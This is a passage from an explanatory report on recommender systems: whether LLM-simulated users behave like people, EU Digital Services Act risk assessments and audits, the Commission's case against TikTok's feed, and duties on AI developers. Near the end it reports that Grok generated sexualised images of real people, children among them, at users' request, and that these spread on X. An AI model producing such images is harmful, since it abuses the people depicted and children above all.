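They did not prevent popular items from dominating. For office products, all four systems ended with a Gini coefficient of exposure between 0.966 and 0.993. For toys, a conventional system ended with the most equal exposure, at 0.760. The codes also showed a narrowing that was only partly visible in the final lists. The first code selects a broad region of the catalogue. In the generative recommender TIGER, the ten most common first codes grew from 27% to 87% of recommendations for office products.

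These results compare recommenders under one set of assumptions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the simulated buyers against real behaviour and ran each configuration only once. Every agent also had to choose one of the five items, so the simulation leaves out people who lose interest and leave. Someone choosing toys may behave very differently from someone reading about politics.

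A single simulation run can be misleading. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated simpler, rule-based agents on four types of network, with ten runs of each. They compared a chronological feed with one that put popular posts first. The choice of feed made no detectable difference on a network of separate communities like Reddit's. On a network like TikTok's, where any post could reach anyone, the popularity ranking cut the average quality of what agents saw from 0.38 to 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. But individual runs ranged from −0.24 to 0.44, because a few early posts dominated, whether they were good or bad. That also depends on old posts staying eligible, so a rule like the one in X's 2025 code, which drops posts after 48 hours, could have changed the result.

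### Do simulated users behave like people?

A language model that can write a convincing post in the style of a retired Republican teacher from Ohio may not follow, share or ignore the same posts as she would. Its training data include much writing about partisan hostility and echo chambers, so it may reproduce a stereotype. If it does, the simulation will produce political camps whether or not real people would form them. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad patterns with two other language models, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

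Other update rules also contain strong assumptions. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, simulates users who each pick one of 30 recommendations completely at random. Some methods of promoting less popular items kept working through repeated retraining. Real users might undo part of that effect by skipping unfamiliar items, which the simulated users could not do. The random rule is unrealistic, but a reader can see exactly what it assumes, which is much harder with a language model.

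Small errors can also compound. If an agent overstates people's preference for one kind of post by 5% in each cycle, and each cycle builds on the last, the error grows to a factor of about two after 15 cycles (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

The most direct test is to give an agent the feed that a real person saw and check whether it predicts what that person did. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because if people repost one post in a hundred, an agent that never reposts is right 99% of the time, but nothing would spread in a network of such agents. The agents should match how often people act, which posts they choose, and how much people differ.

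Researchers can also compare the simulated network with a real one. This is a weaker test, because many different processes produce a network in which a few accounts have most of the followers. A simulation could match that pattern and still respond wrongly to a new ranking.

A simulation is more informative when it models a change that researchers have already tested on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated three ways of promoting verified news with 13,835 language-model agents, and compared one of them, adding news to the feed, with a similar study of people. The simulated effect had the same direction as the effect on people and was similar in size after adjusting for the amount of news added. The simulation's main finding was that moving news to the top of the feed worked best, but the researchers validated only the effect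 of adding news.

A harder test would use experiments with less obvious results. A good simulation of Facebook in 2020 should reproduce the finding that a chronological feed changed what people saw but not their political attitudes. A simulation of X in 2023 should reproduce the finding that switching the algorithm on shifted opinions but switching it off did not reverse the shift. These studies may be in the language model's training data, so researchers should also publish predictions for experiments that haven't finished.

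Even passing those tests would mostly confirm *b*, because they randomized individuals. The main reason to simulate a network is to learn *c*, so the simulation should also reproduce experiments that randomized in two ways. For Facebook's job advertisements, it should give an increase of about 72% when it randomizes users and about 50% when it randomizes commuting zones. If it gets the first number right and the second wrong, its agents may respond to their own feeds as people do, but we can't trust it to predict what happens when everyone's feed changes.

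## Risk assessments, audits and data access required by law

Only a platform can assign its viewers and creators to separate worlds or count what every user saw, and it has little reason to publish results that make it look bad. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires some of this work. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, as the European Board for Digital Services explains in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, listed 28 such services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and ChatGPT, which it had added in August.

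These companies must deal with systemic risks, meaning risks to society from the design, functioning or use of their services. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that the duty "attaches to the machinery, not to individual posts".

| Article | What the company must do | Evidence this produces |
|---|---|---|
| 34, risk assessment | Assess at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, how its recommender system affects systemic risks | The company's own ratings and reasons |
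| 35, mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as testing and changing the ranking | Descriptions of the measures, sometimes with results |
| 37, audit | Pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year | A published opinion, with recommendations if the auditor finds faults |
| 40, data access | Give data to regulators and to researchers studying systemic risks | Independent studies, some of them using internal records |

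The systemic risks covered by the Act include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. A feed of honest posts that scared patients out of taking a tablet could therefore count as a systemic risk. But the Act doesn't specify which metric a company should use to detect such a risk.

### How TikTok assessed its own feed

TikTok's 2025 assessment shows how much this leaves to the company. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok recognized the system-level risk that watching many similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm people even if every video follows its rules.

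TikTok gave a single set of ratings, for both minors and adults, to a broad category that includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The rating could stay the same if fewer teenagers tried dangerous challenges but more of them saw long runs of videos about sadness.

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. TikTok supported the medium rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, removals can't show whether it works.

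A better measure would include the share of sad videos in each user's feed over a month or so, as well as the longest unbroken run of them. Even if dispersion prevented one sad video from following another, a feed could still alternate between sad videos and others, and someone who watched 200 videos a day would see 100 sad ones.

TikTok may have had much better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repetition. Such tests are also ethically difficult. The control group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos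 about sadness and suicide. One case can't show whether the changes would have saved him, but a company that already suspects harm needs a strong reason to keep a safeguard from so many people.

### The Commission's case against the feed

Only the European Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which a feed keeps serving more of the same (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

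Martin reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those showing "what I eat in a day". Officials said such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. All of them would have passed an output-level test. The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They concluded that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

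The finding about the button is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, in which the button sharply reduced cooking videos, because they counted only the next 200 videos. But outsiders can't check the Commission's result, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence, and called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

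Chan adds that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users explicitly say they want and make its controls easier to reach. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter gives some reason to expect that this would make the feed calmer, since tweets that readers said they wanted contained less anger. But the study covered a different platform and measured opinions about single tweets rather than the effects of repeated exposure.

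Officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. In two earlier sets of findings, regulators had criticized recommendations as one part of addictive design. The February findings against TikTok focused on infinite scrolling (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The July findings against Instagram and Facebook also covered autoplay and notifications (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*).

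These findings are all preliminary. By 6 November 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. Temu and AliExpress are online shops, and the fine on X concerned its checkmarks, advertising archive and researcher access, so no company had yet paid a fine for how it ranks a social media feed. The TikTok investigation had been open since February 2024, and the feed may have changed a great deal since then.

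Annual risk assessments don't guarantee that a company will reduce the risks it identifies. On 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had received billions of impressions in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the Commission, Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports.

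### What the auditors check

An auditor should notice when a company supports a rating with irrelevant data. But an analysis of published audit reports, cited in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), found that auditors mostly use methods developed for financial reporting and IT controls. An auditor using these methods might confirm that TikTok has dispersion software and that managers approved it, but not test whether it makes anyone's feed less repetitive.

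Critics also object that the auditors work for the companies they judge. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest. An auditor can't have provided the company with related non-audit services in the previous year, serve it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company still chooses next year's auditor, so a lenient firm may expect more business than a strict one. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on platforms. Even then, an auditor who reads only documents could miss what the feed does.

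Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users to the annual audits. They demonstrated the idea in December 2025 with pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17, and the other had a stated age of 20 or 21. The two shared a gender and an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, with an interest in politics, because its videos were hard to classify. Each simulated user scrolled for an hour a day for ten days and liked every video that matched its interest.

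The Act forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but it counts content as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, the video falls outside the ban. The researchers used an AI model to find both kinds of advertising among 7,095 videos.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Videos recommended | 2,395 | 4,700 |
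| Advertisements under the Act's definition | 28 | 515 |
| – matching the account's interest | 4 (14%) | 109 (21%) |
| Other commercial videos | 237 | 566 |
| – matching the account's interest | 217 (92%) | 450 (80%) |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban, but that minors still receive closely targeted commercial videos, most of them unlabelled. An auditor who checked only formal advertisements would miss about 90% of the commercial videos shown to the minors' accounts.

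The evidence for compliance is weak because it consists of only 28 advertisements, and three of the seven shown to the gaming account matched its interest. The 92% could also arise without any targeting of commercial videos, because an account that likes every beauty video will get a feed full of beauty videos, many of them commercial. To show that TikTok targets commercial videos in particular, researchers would have to compare them with the non-commercial videos in the same feeds. Either way, the effect on a 16-year-old who worries about her looks may be the same.

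The gap is limited to the specific ban, because the Act still requires TikTok to assess how its recommender system affects minors, whoever pays for the videos. Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, so that the ban would apply without a debate about systemic risk.

### What researchers can request

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Vetted researchers, approved by a national regulator, can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service.

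The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Digital Services Act*. Their preamble gives individual exposure histories and A/B test results as examples of data that researchers can request. With exposure histories, a researcher could calculate *r* for a kind of post and find how many users see little else, which test accounts and public view counters can't reveal. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, take readers away from news sites. The Act gives researchers no right to change a ranking, though, so they still depend on platforms for experiments.

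Even public data has caused disputes. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) reports that in July 2026, seven months after the fine, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its researcher access. The legality of test accounts is also uncertain. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts may have violated TikTok's terms of service, but argue that Article 40 permits this for research on systemic risks. Whether platforms and courts accept that argument matters for future audits, since bot detection has already cut short one audit of TikTok.

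Companies object that sharing data endangers users' privacy. A viewing history can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a person's sexuality, even without a name attached. But researchers can answer many questions with group totals alone. To check the feeds of patients taking the blood-pressure tablet, a platform could group users by the share of posts they saw about the tablet that mentioned headaches (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and report how many users were in each group. For studies that need individual histories, researchers must show that they can keep the data secure, and the platform can let them analyse it in a protected system without taking a copy.

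The Act also lets a platform ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or other confidential information, or weaken its security, but the platform has to propose another way of answering the question. Studying what a feed does rarely requires the full code. One Commission official said of the TikTok investigation that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". A company could still use these objections to delay a study until its results are out of date.

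### Testing a ranking before launch

Ofcom, the United Kingdom's regulator, commissioned *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023) to learn how companies could test their own rankings for harm. The report groups the methods into observation, self-report and experiment. A company can observe its "violative view rate", the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules, or ask users at random moments what they have just seen. Both methods describe what happens, but an experiment can show whether a design choice caused it.

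Companies can test a new ranking in stages so that a bad one reaches few people. Some services have a simulated copy of their platform in which bots imitate users. A company could try the ranking there, then give it to 1% of real users, and launch it only if both tests go well. Suppose that in the 1% test, watch time rises by 2% but harmful videos go from 10 to 13 of every 10,000 views. A company that recorded only watch time would miss this increase and launch the ranking.

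Under Ofcom's code on illegal content, part of the Online Safety Act 2023 regime, some platforms should record safety metrics when they test rankings on real users. This applies to platforms with a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content. Under the codes for protecting children, in force since July 2025, higher-risk platforms should also keep content likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. Companies can use other methods that meet the same legal duties.

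These duties mostly concern content that is illegal or harmful to children, so they would not cover a feed that misled adults with true posts about a tablet. The EU's duties are wider, but the UK's request for safety measurements during tests is more specific about what evidence a company should collect.

The Ofcom study warns that live experiments require large amounts of data, special software and skilled engineers, which small services may not have. It suggests these services rely on observation and surveys or get outside help. Even a well-funded test that gives a new ranking to 1% of users would miss most of what happens when everybody's feed changes, so a company should keep measuring after launch.

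### Duties on AI developers

Laws for AI developers base their requirements on the model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Here, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from a model's capabilities rather than from a platform.

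A voluntary code published in 2025 helps developers follow these rules. It lists four risks they should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the most relevant to feeds because it includes using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations. But helping 100 patients write honestly about their headaches is not manipulation, even if a platform spreads their posts widely.

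California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those audits will raise the same questions about who pays and what the auditor tests.

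### Does anyone answer for the combination?

When an AI model and a large platform's feed together cause harm in the EU, the developer or the platform is usually still responsible, even if the developer doesn't control the feed and the platform didn't build the model.

The clearest case is Grok on X, which users asked in late 2025 and early 2026 to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and that spread on X. None of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. Yet Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems", and Vergnolle argues that Grok must be one or the other.

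The Commission has been investigating since January 2026 whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended an older investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the switch to a Grok-based system, according to IT-Online. If Vergnolle is right, X was legally responsible for the risk but left it out of its assessment.

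A platform can also be responsible for content made with other companies' models. Some of the scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission told Meta to deal with them without first establishing whose model had made them. The same law can also apply to developers. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might count as a related system, which would bring it into the assessment.

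The two laws still leave gaps. Under the AI Act's preamble, regulators should presume that the developer of a model that is part of a very large platform has met the Act's risk duties, unless the model poses significant risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. If the platform leaves the model out of its assessment and nobody objects, this presumption could mean no one examines the model under either law. A small model on a forum with five million users may fall below both laws' thresholds, though El and Zou's experiment suggests that small models can still do harm.

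The laws also don't require anyone to combine the failure rate of the developer's model with the platform's *r*, or require the two companies to share these figures with each other. A company could fulfil every duty and still not know how much harmful exposure its model and another company's feed cause together.

The claim is more accurate for the three American state laws. They regulate developers and address catastrophes, so they wouldn't require anyone to assess a feed that slowly misinforms patients. Other American laws may apply after someone has been harmed, or when the user is a child.

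### Vague risks and lawful speech

Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, objects that companies have to protect "vaguely-defined and contestable values" such as civic discourse and well-being. If nobody has defined harm to civic discourse, a company can choose a measure on which it does well. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, reports from a series of activities with outside researchers that they could identify possible cases of systemic risk despite the vague definitions, and that many of their difficulties were practical. This only partly answers Griffin's objection, because people who agree that something might be a risk can still disagree about how serious it is.

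The European Board for Digital Services could make the duties clearer through its annual reports, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the first report for summarizing what platforms had already published and naming no good practices, although the Act requires the Board to identify best practices. Chapman wants platforms to report specific measures for each risk and independent monitors to check the results. The Commission's 2025 agreement with AliExpress, which appointed a monitoring trustee, is a model for this. A limit on how much of a user's feed can concern one theme is easy to monitor, but it is much harder to agree on a number for civic discourse.

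Vague duties are most dangerous when they concern lawful speech. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, and its TikTok case concerns only legal videos. To avoid a fine, TikTok might show everyone fewer videos about sadness, including those in which bereaved people comfort one another. During an election campaign, a government could describe its opponents' posts as a threat to civic discourse.

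Officials reply that the changes they want in the TikTok case concern how the feed uses people's behaviour, not the removal of content. The Act also lists freedom of expression and media pluralism among the rights that companies must consider, so a platform has to assess the risk of suppressing too much. These protections help, but they depend on the judgement of the same companies and Commission. Limiting repetition on every topic would be more neutral than limiting it for sadness alone, though it would also annoy people who want to see many videos on a topic like cooking.

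A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Because the rule does not single out topics, it gives officials less room to favour particular opinions. But a platform could add one survey question to its ranking, give the answer almost no weight and claim to comply. Regulators would have to compare children's feeds before and after the change to see whether it made any difference.
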